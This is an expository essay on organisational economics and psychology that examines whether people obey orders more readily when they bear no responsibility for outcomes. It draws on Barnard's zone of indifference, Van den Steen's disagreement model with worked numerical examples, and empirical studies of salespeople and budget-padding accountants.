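# Responsibility for outcomes and willingness to follow orders

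## The claim and the distinctions it depends on

A manager at a furniture company tells a buyer to order all of next season's oak from a new, cheaper supplier. The buyer thinks the supplier will deliver late, and would split the order between two firms if the choice were hers. She earns a fixed salary, so her pay will be the same even if the oak comes late and the workshop stands idle. If it comes on time, the saving will count toward someone else's results. Arguing would mean an unpleasant afternoon and might lose her some of her manager's goodwill, so she places the order.

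Now suppose the company makes her personally answerable for deliveries. Her bonus depends on whether the oak arrives on time, regardless of who chose the supplier. She has the same opinion of the supplier, and her manager can still make her life difficult. But following the instruction now means risking her bonus on a plan she expects to fail, so she has much more reason to object, refuse, or quietly split the order.

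The example illustrates the general claim that people follow orders more readily when nobody will blame or credit them for the outcome. Writers in several fields have arrived at versions of this claim. The economist Van den Steen (2005), in *Too Motivated?*, derived one from a model of an employee who openly disagrees with the boss. The psychologist Stanley Milgram wrote of an "agentic state" in which a person sees himself as the instrument of another's wishes and therefore as not responsible. Economists call the person who gives the order the principal and the person who carries it out or refuses it the agent.

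The claim matters to anyone who assigns people to carry out, check or stop decisions, because those jobs call for different amounts of obedience. A company mostly wants its buyers to buy what it has decided to buy, but it wants less obedience from an inspector who can halt a production line or an operator who can switch off an automated system. If responsibility for results makes people less obedient, then whoever assigns it is also, perhaps unknowingly, changing how often people refuse orders. But an inspector who has no responsibility for the result may approve everything.

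### What counts as obedience

Obedience means doing what an authority says when one would otherwise have done something else. The buyer obeys when she orders all the oak from the new supplier, because without the instruction she would have split the order. A colleague who already preferred the new supplier would place the same order without obeying in this sense. If the manager changes the buyer's mind by showing her the supplier's delivery records, she is persuaded rather than obedient, because she would now place the order without being told to. All three cases look the same from the outside, so obedience is hard to measure because one has to know, or arrange, what the person would have done without the instruction.

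In *The Proverbs of Administration*, the political scientist Simon (1946) defined accepting authority slightly more widely, as letting another person's decision guide one's behaviour, whatever one thinks of its merits. This includes people who have no opinion at all. In Simon's example, a fireman's officers decide whether he uses a two-inch hose or a fire extinguisher. Authority allows an organisation to place each decision with the people who can make it most expertly, and so to use more expertise than it could if every employee decided everything for himself. Obedience is therefore not a defect in itself. The buyer may be wrong about the new supplier, and the manager may know that it has just doubled its fleet of lorries.

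Fear of punishment is only one motive for obeying. The penalty for disobedience is what the agent loses by refusing, whatever the outcome, such as a reprimand, a bad afternoon or, at worst, the job. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) lists three kinds of influence that Simon thought supervisors had over staff: formal authority, which rests on the power to hire and fire; loyalty to the organisation; and training. In *Administrative Behavior* he preferred the word "influencing" to "directing" because giving orders is only one of several ways supervisors affect what their staff do. A loyal buyer might place the order without any threat. In the example, both versions of her job carried the same threat, but they differed in how much she stood to gain or lose from the delivery itself.

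### Stake, felt responsibility and blame

The outcome stake is everything the agent gains from success or loses from failure. It includes pay, praise, blame and personal concern, so a fixed salary alone does not reduce it to zero. If the buyer has friends in the workshop and hates to see them sent home, she has a stake in the oak however she is paid.

Felt responsibility is how much she sees a late delivery as her own doing. Blame from others is separate, and a slightly contrived example can change any one of the three without changing the other two.

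Suppose the company pays every employee, even the receptionist, a bonus if the oak arrives on time. The buyer now has more at stake, but nobody, including the buyer, thinks the delivery is any more her doing than before.

Or suppose her pay stays the same, but a week after placing the order she remembers that she first put the new supplier on the shortlist. No one else knows. She now sees a late delivery as partly her doing. Her felt responsibility has risen, but her stake rises only if this troubles her, because the discomfort then becomes part of it.

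Finally, suppose she has left for another firm by the time the oak fails to arrive, and her old manager tells everyone that the supplier was her idea. She now gets the blame, but she never hears of it, loses nothing by it, and thinks about the order exactly as she did before.

These cases are artificial because in working life the three mostly occur together. People lose promotions when they are blamed, and those who feel responsible for something usually mind when it goes wrong, so both blame and felt responsibility tend to increase a person's stake in the outcome. This is also why writers easily confuse the three. Evidence about how responsible people feel cannot substitute for evidence about how they respond to pay, or the reverse. For example, a finding that orders make people feel less responsible does not show what the same people would do if their pay depended on the result.

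Blame can fall on someone other than the person whose choices made the difference. Karimova and LeMay (2026), in *When no one is responsible*, observe that after major organisational failures people often hold individual leaders responsible when in many cases the problem lies in the structure of the organisation. But whether an agent obeys depends less on whether the blame is accurate than on whether the agent expects it. The buyer decides before the oak is due, so if she expects the company to look for a culprit and stop looking once it gets to her, that will affect her decision even if the blame would be unfair.

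### Outcome accountability and process accountability

Organisations can hold people accountable in two ways. Outcome accountability means judging people by their results, while process accountability means judging them by how they made their decisions or whether they followed procedure.

If the company judges the buyer by outcomes, she gets credit for an on-time delivery even if she picked the supplier by tossing a coin, and she is blamed for a late one even if a flood closed the road. If it judges her by process, it checks her file to see whether she asked for competing quotes and checked the supplier's references. With a good file she isn't blamed when the oak comes late, and with a bad one she may be blamed even when it comes early. Judging by outcomes therefore holds people responsible for luck, while judging by process can reward a mistake if it is well documented.

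Process accountability also covers two practices that probably affect obedience in opposite ways. One is to ask the buyer to explain how she weighed the evidence, which leaves her room to depart from an instruction if her reasons are good. The other is to ask only whether she followed the manual, whatever her reasons. If the manual tells buyers to follow their manager's instructions, this second practice in effect penalizes disobedience.

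### The zones of indifference and acceptance

The buyer has at least formed an opinion about her instruction. People form no opinion about most of the orders they receive at work, and the best-known account of why comes from Chester Barnard's *The Functions of the Executive*, published in 1938 when he was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company. Barnard held that an order carries authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. The management scholar Iino points out in *Chester Barnard and His Images of Organization* that authority in this account runs from the bottom up, contrary to the usual picture of it as something superiors possess and send down.

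Barnard asked readers to imagine all the orders an employee might receive, arranged by how acceptable she finds them. She would plainly refuse some, and others would be barely acceptable or barely unacceptable. She would follow the rest without question, not much minding what they are, and these make up her "zone of indifference." The zone is wider the more the inducements of the job exceed its burdens.

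Simon adopted the idea, called it the zone of acceptance, and gave it an economic basis. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) starts from the difference between a contract of sale and a contract of employment. It models when rational parties would prefer employment and what limits they would place on the employer's authority. Someone who sells a table promises a particular table at a particular price, whereas someone who takes a job accepts a wage and lets the employer decide later, within limits, which of many tasks she will do. She gives up little by leaving the choice open if she hardly cares which task the employer picks, but the more she cares, the more reason she has to want tighter limits.

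In these terms, the claim about responsibility is that a larger stake in the outcome narrows the zone, at least for orders the agent thinks are mistaken. When the buyer is on a fixed salary, she does not much mind where the oak comes from, and the instruction falls well inside her zone. Once her bonus depends on the delivery, the same instruction from the same manager falls near the edge of the zone or outside it.

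The zone also varies with the subject of the order and with who gives it. Simon noted that a line officer who follows the accounting department's rules for requisitions is under that department's authority on that subject, even though he takes his other orders elsewhere. The administrative theorist Luther Gulick had warned that giving one worker several bosses led to confusion and irresponsibility. Simon partly agreed, but thought better-informed decisions might justify these problems. He found it easier to defend a narrower rule that when two orders conflict, the subordinate should have one definite person to obey, and the organisation should punish the subordinate only for disobeying that person. Without such a rule, an employee may be blamed whichever order she follows.

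Talk of acceptance can make work sound more voluntary than it is, since the boss usually has the last word. *The Concept of Authority* addresses this by separating the considerations that apply at the boundary of Simon's zone from those that apply inside it, so that coercion and consent can coexist. The buyer's fear of losing her job may help determine which orders she will accept, even if she doesn't think about it when she gets a routine one.

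During the Second World War, Barnard headed the United Service Organizations, a federation of six voluntary bodies that looked after American troops. Many of its workers were unpaid volunteers, and he had to rely on moral persuasion where a telephone company could rely on authority. According to Iino, Barnard later reproached himself for discussing authority without saying enough about responsibility and how the two relate, and by 1950 he was arguing that responsibility should come first. In *Barnard's Regret*, Dubnick and Justice (2014) develop this idea by replacing self-interested indifference with what they call ethical acceptance, in which people go along with what the organisation needs because they regard doing so as right.

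The change of word affects how widely the claim applies, because the claim fits an indifferent buyer much better than one who thinks she has a duty to follow the company's decisions. The indifferent buyer places the order because she does not mind, and a bonus gives her a reason to mind. The dutiful buyer may keep placing the order even with a good deal of her own money at risk. She may also refuse an order she considers wrong, even on a fixed salary with nothing to gain.

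### When responsibility encourages compliance

So far, making someone responsible has meant making her answerable for results, which encourages her to use her own judgement. But in ordinary speech it often means that she will be in trouble if she departs from her instructions and things go badly. This encourages her to comply, which reverses the prediction.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The buyer thinks the new supplier has a 60 per cent chance of delivering late, and a split order has a 30 per cent chance of arriving late. If she goes against her manager, she loses goodwill worth £100 to her, whether or not the oak is late. We assume she cares only about money and goodwill.

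If she earns a fixed salary, following the instruction costs her nothing and departing from it costs her £100, so she follows it. If the company takes £1,000 off her bonus for any late delivery, whoever chose the supplier, she expects to lose £600 by following the instruction and £400 by departing from it (£300 for the risk of lateness plus the £100), so she departs from it. If the company takes the £1,000 only when the oak is late and she departed from the instruction, she again loses nothing by following it and still expects to lose £400 by departing from it, so she follows it.

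In this last arrangement the instruction gives her blame cover, which is protection from blame for a bad outcome because she did what someone had ordered or recommended. The arrangement makes her more obedient than she was on the fixed salary, when departing from the instruction would have cost her only £100, yet the company could sincerely describe it as holding its buyers responsible for late deliveries. She may also get little credit for departing from the instruction, because if she splits the order and the oak arrives on time, nobody will know whether the new supplier would have been late.

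## An employee who disagrees with the boss: Van den Steen's model

The furniture buyer had more reason to depart from her instructions once her bonus depended on the delivery, regardless of who had chosen the supplier. In 2005 Eric Van den Steen, an economist then at MIT's Sloan School of Management, built a model, revised in 2007, that gives the exact conditions under which this happens. Economists usually recommend tying pay to results when employees' interests differ from their employer's. In Van den Steen's model, the same pay can give the employee a reason to disobey, because employee and employer both want the project to succeed and disagree only about how.

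### Open disagreement

A principal and an agent have a project that will either succeed or fail. The agent must choose between two actions, only one of which is right. The principal orders one and the agent thinks the other is right. Each knows what the other believes, and neither has any evidence that the other lacks. Economists say such people have differing priors, meaning they started with different beliefs and may still disagree after seeing the same facts.

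Many models of authority instead trace such conflicts to differences in what people know or want. If the buyer thought her manager knew more about the supplier than she did, his order would be evidence, and she would become less sure of her own view. Van den Steen rules this out. In *Authority versus Persuasion* (2008), a later paper with the same assumption, he has the two accept that people sometimes disagree. The buyer wants the oak to arrive and thinks her manager is wrong about how to get it. She isn't trying to avoid work or help a cousin at the other timber firm.

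### When the agent obeys

Let v be the agent's confidence in her own view, meaning the probability she gives to her own action being right. It is more than one half, because otherwise she would agree with the principal. She gives the ordered action a probability of 1 − v of being right. Whichever action she takes, she gains a reward r if the project succeeds and suffers blame b if it fails. If she disobeys, she also suffers a penalty c.

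If she obeys, she expects success with probability 1 − v and failure with probability v, so obeying is worth

(1 − v)r − vb.

If she disobeys, the probabilities change places and she pays the penalty, so disobeying is worth

vr − (1 − v)b − c.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives (2v − 1)r + (2v − 1)b − c. She obeys when this is zero or less, which means when

c ≥ (r + b)(2v − 1).

The reward and the blame affect her decision only through their sum, s, which is her outcome stake. She obeys if and only if c ≥ s(2v − 1), where 2v − 1 is the chance she gives her own action minus the chance she gives the ordered one.

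If the buyer is 80 per cent sure of her own view, this difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. She obeys if the penalty for disobeying is at least 0.6 times her stake, which is 0.06 for a stake of 0.1, 0.30 for a stake of 0.5 and 0.60 for a stake of 1. If the unit is £1,000, a buyer with a £100 stake in the oak will obey to avoid a £60 penalty, while a buyer with a £1,000 stake will disobey unless the penalty is at least £600.

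In practice the penalty varies with the order and the manager's mood. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the buyer disobeys 6 per cent of the orders she disagrees with when her stake is 0.1, 30 per cent when it is 0.5 and 60 per cent when it is 1. These percentages depend on the even spread of penalties. If the penalty were always at least 0.7, she would obey at all three stakes, and someone comparing them would wrongly conclude that the stake made no difference.

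Because the model adds r and b together, equal amounts of credit and blame have the same effect on obedience. A buyer who gets £500 for an on-time delivery and a buyer who loses £500 for a late one would both need a £300 penalty to make them obey. In both cases £500 depends on the result, and each buyer thinks her own plan is more likely to secure it. The second buyer is £500 worse off whatever happens, so she would want a higher salary to make up for it. Many people also mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and for them blame would count for more than the same amount of credit.

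Van den Steen explicitly states the corollary that people who will get neither blame nor praise for an outcome should be more willing to follow orders. If s = 0, the required penalty is zero, however confident the agent is. A buyer who is 99 per cent sure that the oak will come late, but has no stake in the outcome, orders it anyway to avoid a mildly unpleasant conversation.

The stake also matters less when the agent's choice has little effect on the result. *Authority versus Persuasion* uses the same condition with one more factor, how much the agent's decision affects the project's success. If the buyer's choice of supplier shifts the chance of success by only a quarter as much as before, a stake of 1 requires a penalty of 0.15 instead of 0.60. A bonus that depends on the whole company's profits may therefore do little to make a junior buyer disobey.

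### Orders or strong incentives

An employer who understands this has to decide how large a stake to give the employee. Van den Steen found two regimes. In one, the employer gives orders and the employee has weak incentives, so she obeys without much threat. In the other, the employee has strong incentives and acts independently.

A simple case shows why a compromise, such as an equal split, works badly. Suppose the project is worth 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, the manager and the buyer are each 80 per cent sure of their own plan, and they can divide the proceeds however they like. If she follows his plan, he thinks the proceeds are worth 0.8 on average and she thinks they are worth 0.2. It makes sense for him to keep all of them, since she would sell him any share for less than he thinks it is worth. If each took half, he would value his half at 0.4 and she would value hers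 at 0.1, for a total of 0.5 instead of 0.8. Her half share would also raise the penalty needed to keep her obedient from zero to 0.30.

By the same reasoning, if she is going to follow her own plan, she should own the whole project. A salaried buyer resembles the first arrangement, while an independent timber merchant, who buys oak with her own money and sells it to the workshop, resembles the second. The better arrangement depends on factors such as which of the two people is more confident, how much it costs to maintain a credible penalty, and whether the buyer has enough money to take on the risk.

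Van den Steen also finds that a bonus may work better when it depends on the boss's opinion of the work than when it depends on the outcome, even if everyone can measure the outcome perfectly. Suppose the company offers the buyer a £300 bonus. If it pays the bonus for an on-time delivery, she has £300 more at stake in the outcome, which raises the penalty needed to make her obey by £180. If the bonus instead depends on the manager approving of how she did the job, she loses it by disobeying, so the £300 becomes part of the penalty. She then follows the order, though her pay depends on pleasing someone who may be wrong about the supplier.

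### Employees who care too much

Some people are intrinsically motivated, meaning they want the project to succeed for its own sake. According to Van den Steen, such people are more likely to disobey and less likely to work under someone's authority. He adds that more intrinsic motivation can leave both the employee and the boss worse off.

An employee could lose by caring more about her work, as in this example with invented numbers. Success is worth 1 to the company, which has to keep the proceeds because the oak is part of a larger production plan. The manager is 80 per cent sure of his plan, the buyer is 80 per cent sure of hers, and the penalty for disobedience is 0.25. If success gives her satisfaction worth 0.4, a penalty of 0.24 is enough to make her obey, so she does. The company then expects 0.8 from the project and she expects 0.08, for a total of 0.88. If success gives her satisfaction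 worth 0.5, the penalty would have to be 0.30, so she disobeys. The company now expects 0.2 and she expects 0.15 after the penalty, for a total of 0.35. Even if the manager stopped giving orders and she faced no penalty, the total would only be 0.6.

The loss lowers her salary, because she and the company have less to divide when they negotiate her pay. If they divide it equally, each gets at most 0.30 instead of 0.44. Van den Steen concluded that a firm may benefit from seeking employees with low intrinsic motivation, and that firms full of motivated people need some way other than authority to coordinate them. One way is to hire people who already share the manager's beliefs, since they have no reason to disobey.

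These gains and losses are estimates by people who disagree, and the model doesn't specify who is right. The company expects only 0.2 from the disobedient buyer because the manager believes her plan will probably fail. If she is right about the supplier, hiring her was a good decision for the company.

### When a larger stake makes people more obedient

The result reverses if the agent has a different reason to disobey. Suppose the buyer agrees with her manager that the new supplier will deliver on time with probability 0.8 and the old one with probability 0.2. But the old supplier takes her to lunch, and dealing with him is worth 0.3 to her whether or not the oak arrives. Leaving aside a constant that is the same for both actions, she gets 0.8s if she follows the order and 0.2s + 0.3 − c if she disobeys. She therefore obeys when c is at least 0.3 − 0.6s.

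Now a larger stake makes her more willing to follow the order, because she thinks following it is more likely to produce the result she is responsible for. The table compares the two cases.

| Outcome stake | Penalty needed if she is 80 per cent sure the order is mistaken | Penalty needed if she agrees with the order but gains 0.3 from the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
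| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

At a stake of 0.5 or more, the buyer with the friendly supplier needs no penalty, because she would choose the new supplier without being ordered to.

In both cases, the penalty needed to make the agent obey equals her private gain from the alternative, plus her stake in the outcome multiplied by how much more likely she thinks the alternative is to succeed. The second term is negative if she thinks the alternative is less likely to succeed than the order. Whether responsibility makes her more or less obedient therefore depends on which action she thinks is more likely to work.

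Van den Steen draws this distinction between differing priors and private benefits, and an employer who mistakes one for the other will choose the wrong remedy. A bonus for punctual delivery will help if buyers ignore their instructions because of the lunches. But if they ignore them because they think the instructions are mistaken, the bonus will encourage them to continue.

### How far the assumptions hold

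In the basic model, the agent cares only about the result and the penalty, not about the ordered act itself. Suppose instead that the buyer finds out the new supplier fells protected forest, and that dealing with such a firm troubles her by an amount worth 0.4, however well the delivery goes. If she also thinks the firm will deliver late, the required penalty becomes 0.4 + 0.6s. Even with no stake in the outcome (s = 0), she refuses unless the penalty is at least 0.4, so freeing someone from blame for the result is not enough to make her do what she thinks is wrong.

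Making the employee answerable for deliveries can also make her more willing to follow an order she thinks is wrong, if she expects it to work. If she gives the forest-felling firm an 80 per cent chance of delivering on time and the alternative 20 per cent, the penalty needed to make her obey is 0.4 − 0.6s. It falls from 0.4 with no stake to 0.1 with a stake of 0.5. Whether responsibility for results makes people refuse bad orders therefore depends on whether "bad" means likely to fail or wrong in itself. This distinction matters a great deal for experiments in which the order is to hurt someone.

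The derivation also requires that credit and blame depend on the result, whichever action the agent took, so it does not apply to a buyer whose instructions protect her from blame.

Confidence may also depend on the stake. A buyer who will lose £1,000 if a delivery is late may phone the supplier's other customers, which she would not have bothered to do on a fixed salary. If what she hears lowers her confidence from 0.8 to 0.6, the required penalty at a stake of 1 drops from 0.60 to 0.20. She is then easier to command than she was with half the stake and her old confidence. But the calls could equally confirm her suspicions. A stake gives people a reason to find out more, and whether this makes them more obedient depends on what they learn.

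In a later paper, Van den Steen studies managers who deliberately try to change an employee's confidence. The manager can pay for new evidence that both people will see, and can also pay to make disobedience costly. Suppose the manager, who is 90 per cent sure of the new supplier, proposes a small trial order that will point to the better plan 70 per cent of the time. He thinks there is a 66 per cent chance that the trial will support him. The buyer, who is 80 per cent sure of her own plan, thinks there is a 62 per cent chance that it will support her, so both are happy to run it.

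If the trial supports the manager, the employee's confidence in her own view falls to 0.63, and at a stake of 1 the penalty needed to make her obey falls from 0.60 to about 0.26. If the trial goes against him, her confidence rises to 0.90 and the penalty needed rises to about 0.81. A manager who can impose a penalty of only 0.4 has little to lose from the trial, because she would disobey him without it. If he can impose 0.7, she already obeys, and an unfavorable result would lead her to disobey. Van den Steen therefore finds that authority and persuasion reinforce each other when authority is weak and substitute for each other when it is strong.

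The same paper gives managers another reason to spend more time persuading employees who have strong incentives, apart from whether those employees would obey. The agent in the model also chooses how hard to work, and effort is worth more on a project that is on the right track. Convincing her that it is on the right track makes her work harder if she has a lot to gain, but changes very little if she doesn't care about the result.

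Van den Steen remarked that he knew of no data that tested the model's prediction about disobedience. Such data would be hard to collect. A researcher would need to know which orders employees disagreed with, because they would have no reason to disobey the others. A manager who expects a strongly motivated buyer to ignore him may also stop giving her orders, and his department's records will then show very little disobedience. Comparing the number of refusals in jobs with large and small stakes could therefore be misleading even if the model is correct.

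### Where the penalty comes from

So far the penalty has been a given number. In *Interpersonal Authority in a Theory of the Firm* (2010), Van den Steen derives authority from how people arrange ownership and pay. A firm owns the assets centrally and gives its employees weak incentives, and together these let the manager give orders that employees follow. In the condition for obedience, weak incentives keep s small. Central ownership plausibly makes c large, because an employee who loses her job leaves the tools, the premises and the customer list behind, while a contractor who owns her van can drive it to the next client.

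This helps explain why a company might bring a project in-house. The buyer's manager could hire an independent merchant to obtain the oak, but the merchant would have her own money at stake and little to fear from him. If he employs a buyer instead, he gets someone who will do it his way. The theory also explains why centralised authority, concentrated ownership and weak incentives tend to occur together in firms.

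The threat of dismissal works only if the manager would be willing to carry it out. *Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník, 2006) models a two-period project in which a manager can sack a disobedient worker after the first period. Orders work only if the worker's cost of looking for another job is high enough and the manager's cost of replacing her is low enough. Suppose a replacement has a 50 per cent chance of sharing the firm's preferences, and the right choice in the second period is worth £10,000 to the firm. The manager will then sack a worker with the opposite preferences only if replacing her costs less than £5,000. If it costs more, the worker knows she won't be sacked and does as she likes.

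It follows that workers who are hard to replace, or who don't mind changing jobs, should get more freedom even when they know no more than their managers do. Marino and colleagues give the example of a university dean who wants to set standards for teaching. Tenured professors are difficult to dismiss and can carry out the standards half-heartedly, so the dean may have to leave teaching to them. In data on American employers from the National Organizations Survey for 1996–97 and 2002, Marino and colleagues also found that workers had more autonomy where replacing them was expensive and where they had good prospects elsewhere. This supports their account of the penalty, although employers may also leave decisions to hard-to-replace workers because those workers know their jobs unusually well. The survey also didn't measure how often workers disobeyed.

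Pay works differently in this model than in Van den Steen's. If dismissing a worker costs the firm little, a bonus can help a manager enforce an order that the threat of dismissal could not enforce alone. If dismissal is expensive, a bonus can lead to more delegation, because it makes the threat of dismissal less believable. Workers in this model disobey because they privately prefer one action, as the buyer with the friendly supplier does. They don't disagree about what is best for the firm, so money can make them easier to command.

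### Other explanations of weak incentives

Economists can observe pay and supervision more easily than disobedience. If strong incentives make employees harder to command, firms should tend to avoid combining them with close control, and there is good evidence that they do. Prendergast (2012), in *The Economics of Wild Goose Chases*, lists seven studies that all found less performance pay where supervisors had more authority over what employees did. Two used national samples, from the United States and Britain, and the others covered American bank branch managers, American division managers, an American sales force, Danish managers and Italian manufacturing workers.

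Prendergast explains this pattern without open disagreement. The boss knows more than the worker about which tasks are productive, and the worker distrusts how the boss will use that knowledge. Some tasks have results that both sides can measure and share. Others benefit the boss in ways a contract cannot cover, perhaps because they improve the firm's image or pay off only after the worker has left. If the boss owes the worker 20 per cent of measured results, he keeps 80 per cent of what a measurable task produces but everything an unmeasurable one produces. He will therefore give her the measurable task only if it is at least 1.25 times as productive as the unmeasurable one.

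The problem gets worse as the boss has more tasks to choose from, because the best task of each type then tends to be about equally productive. In Prendergast's simplest version, with one task of each type and a 20 per cent share, the worker has a 40 per cent chance of getting a measurable task. With five of each type the chance is about 16 per cent, and with twenty of each it is below 1 per cent. A bonus she will almost never collect gives her no reason to work hard, so the firm may as well not offer one.

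In Van den Steen's model, strong incentives undermine orders, whereas in Prendergast's model, the power to give orders undermines incentives. Both models imply weak incentives where bosses have authority, so the seven studies do not distinguish between them. Prendergast also mentions other explanations, such as that firms use performance pay mainly where workers know more than their bosses and orders therefore make least sense. Studying firms that adopt rules limiting which tasks a boss may assign could help separate the two models. If Prendergast is right, such rules should make bonuses more effective, but in Van den Steen's model, strong bonuses would still undermine any remaining orders that an employee thinks are mistaken.

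The negative relationship does not hold in every model. Prendergast finds that where incentives cost little to provide, a better-informed boss lowers their cost further. Meagher, Prasad and Wait (2025), in *Instructions and Incentives in Organizations*, go further and conclude that instruction-giving and incentive pay occur together. They also find that less able, less confident workers respond more to instructions, which gives firms a reason to turn away overqualified applicants.

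This only appears to contradict Van den Steen, because "instructions" here means something closer to training. In an earlier version of the model, Meagher, Prasad and Wait (2022) describe an agent who chooses between two courses of action and then has to carry it out. She and her employer agree on the facts and both want the chosen course done well, but she prefers the less valuable one. The employer teaches her only how to carry out the course it prefers, so that she would do that one well and the other badly. Their example is IBM in the 1980s, which wanted its salespeople to solve customers' business problems when they might have found it easier to pitch new hardware. The company gave them an interactive system for practising the new kind of sales call with an actor on a screen.

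A larger stake helps the employer here. Suppose the agent's mistakes would cost 0.8 on average without instruction, and instruction halves that cost. Instruction then makes the employer's preferred course more attractive to her by 0.2 if she bears half the cost of her mistakes, and by 0.4 if she bears all of it, so with the larger stake it outweighs a stronger preference for the other course. To support the link between instruction and pay, Meagher and colleagues cite a 1997 study of steel mills by Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, in which mills with a lot of training and communication between managers and operators were also more likely to use incentive pay.

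Franchising combines detailed instructions with very strong incentives, since a franchisee follows the chain's methods but keeps much of what her outlet earns. Meagher and colleagues offer it as an example of the two working together. This is consistent with Van den Steen's result as long as the franchisee believes in the methods, because she then has a financial reason to learn them thoroughly. If she becomes convinced that head office has chosen the wrong menu for her town, she stands to gain by changing it.

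## Salespeople, accountants and managers judged by results

Van den Steen knew of no data that tested his prediction about disobedience, but a marketing study had come close to testing it eleven years earlier. For *An Empirical Test of the Consequences of Behavior- and Outcome-Based Sales Control Systems* (1994), Richard Oliver and Erin Anderson surveyed salespeople in the electronic components industry. Salespeople judged by results were less accepting of authority and direction than those judged by how they worked. Khusainova (2023), in *The effect of sales force control systems on cognitive and affective motivation*, gives their sample as 347 and their response rate as 64 per cent.

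### Salespeople on commission

Marketing scholars call it outcome control when a salesperson gets little direction from her manager and earns much of her income from commission or bonuses. Under behaviour control, the manager watches how she sells, tells her what to change and judges her partly on whether she does. The two correspond roughly to outcome and process accountability.

Oliver and Anderson's questionnaire covers supervision, evaluation and pay, so a salesperson who scores high on outcome control differs from her colleagues in several ways. Commission gives her a larger stake in the outcome. A manager who seldom checks on her also has fewer chances to punish her for disobeying.

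Suppose a saleswoman is 80 per cent sure that her manager's sales pitch is wrong. In Van den Steen's model, if her stake is 0.25 and the penalty for disobeying is 0.2, she uses the pitch, because a penalty of 0.15 is enough to make her obey. If her firm then doubles her stake and halves the supervision, it would take a penalty of 0.30 to make her obey, but she faces one of only 0.1, so she drops the pitch. Either change alone would have had the same effect. Even if outcome control makes salespeople less obedient, the survey can't show how much of the effect comes from their stake in the result.

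A correlation also cannot show that the control system changed anyone. Independent people may choose commission jobs because they dislike having a boss. In a hypothetical example, independent people score 4 out of 10 for acceptance of authority and everyone else scores 7, however their firms pay them. If independent people hold 70 per cent of commission jobs and 30 per cent of salaried ones, the average will be 4.9 among commission staff and 6.1 among salaried staff. This gap of 1.2 points would exist even though commission affected nobody.

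*An empirical investigation of the antecedents of salesforce control systems* tested 11 hypotheses about how firms choose to manage their salespeople, including some about the salespeople's characteristics, on 270 German sales organisations. Many of the hypotheses were supported, but larger sales forces made less use of behaviour control, the opposite of what the theory predicted. Size could therefore produce its own misleading correlation between the type of control and willingness to follow orders, if people in large sales forces hardly know their managers and care less about what those managers want.

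People's attitudes may also affect how they describe their jobs. A salesperson who resents her manager might report both that he gives her no useful direction and that she wouldn't take it if he did. Lapierre and Sinclair-Desgagné (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Perceptual Incongruence Between Sales Managers and Salespeople*, gave versions of Oliver and Anderson's questionnaire to sales managers and salespeople in three Canadian high-tech industries. The two groups differed in how they saw the control system as a whole and its components. Khusainova lists Oliver and Anderson's 1994 survey as using managers' answers too, which would reduce this problem. But Lapierre and Sinclair-Desgagné describe it as a survey of salespeople only, and add that Oliver and Anderson suggested surveying managers next.

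Many firms also use both kinds of control. Oliver and Anderson found such hybrids in their 1995 follow-up, *Behavior- and Outcome-Based Sales Control Systems*. In Khusainova's survey of 196 salespeople, those who reported more control of results usually also reported more control of methods (the correlation was 0.67). The model makes no general prediction about how obedient people under both kinds of control will be, because they have a large stake in the outcome and a manager watching them.

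In 1994, Oliver and Anderson also linked behaviour control with higher intrinsic motivation, which seems to conflict with Van den Steen's expectation that intrinsically motivated people would be harder to command. Perhaps the salespeople under behaviour control believed in their managers' methods. They may also have had less at stake overall than colleagues who needed commission to pay their rent. The link may not be reliable, since in Khusainova's survey neither kind of control had a statistically significant effect on how much salespeople sought challenges, one of her two measures of intrinsic motivation.

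A firm could get better evidence by moving randomly chosen branches to commission while keeping supervision the same. It would also have to ask salespeople in advance which instructions they disagreed with.

### Accountants who padded a budget

Management accountants prepare budgets for the managers they work under, and those managers often want budgets that are easy to meet. A department that expects to spend £900,000 might ask for £1 million. Accountants call the extra £100,000 budgetary slack.

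Davis, DeZoort and Kopp (2006), in *The Effect of Obedience Pressure and Perceived Responsibility on Management Accountants' Creation of Budgetary Slack*, ran an experiment with 77 management accountants. Each made an initial budget recommendation and then came under pressure from an immediate superior to add slack, which company policy explicitly forbade. Almost half of them added it, although most participants described creating slack as unfair, unjust or contrary to their duties.

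The accountants who added slack rated themselves less responsible for their budget decision than those who refused. This fits the claim that people obey more readily when they don't feel responsible, but it doesn't show that a weak sense of responsibility led them to give in, because they gave their ratings after making the decision. Someone who has just broken company policy has a reason to see the decision as her boss's, whatever she thought beforehand.

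The refusers may also account for some of the gap. An accountant who has stood up to her superior can be proud of it, and may claim more responsibility for her budget than she would for an ordinary one. A comparison group that prepared the same budget without pressure would help show whether compliance lowered the ratings or refusal raised them.

Or perhaps both groups were simply describing what happened. The accountant who refused went against her superior's wishes, while the one who complied did what the superior asked, so the superior had a share in the result. In that case the lower rating is neither a cause of obedience nor an excuse for it.

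Tantri (2018), in *Pengaruh Mediasi dari Perceived Responsibilty terhadap Hubungan antara Obedience Pressure dan Budgetary Slack*, tried to establish the causal order statistically. She surveyed 100 people in Indonesia who were involved in company budgets. Those under more pressure to obey created more budgetary slack and felt less responsible, and those who felt less responsible created more slack. Tantri concluded that pressure increased slack partly by making people feel less responsible.

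However, the analysis assumes this order without testing it. If pressure led people to create slack, and creating slack then led them to disclaim responsibility, a survey that measured everything at once could produce the same correlations. To establish the order, researchers have to change people's responsibility before they decide, as Dutch psychologists did in the Utrecht procedure, a variation on Milgram's experiments.

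*The Effect of Accountability Pressure and Perceived Levels of Honesty on Budgetary Slack Creation* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment on budgets in which subordinates had private information and no superior asked for slack. Those who faced accountability pressure created less slack than those who did not. So pressure from above can lead to more slack or less, depending on what the person applying it wants.

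### How much blame an order removes

If the accountants who complied did feel less responsible, they were judging themselves as most people seem to judge others. *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace* (Hamilton and Sanders, 1995) reports a 1993 survey of random samples of 602 people in and around Washington, 597 in the Moscow region and 600 in greater Tokyo. Each respondent heard four stories about employees whose actions led to harm, and rated how responsible each employee was from 0 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

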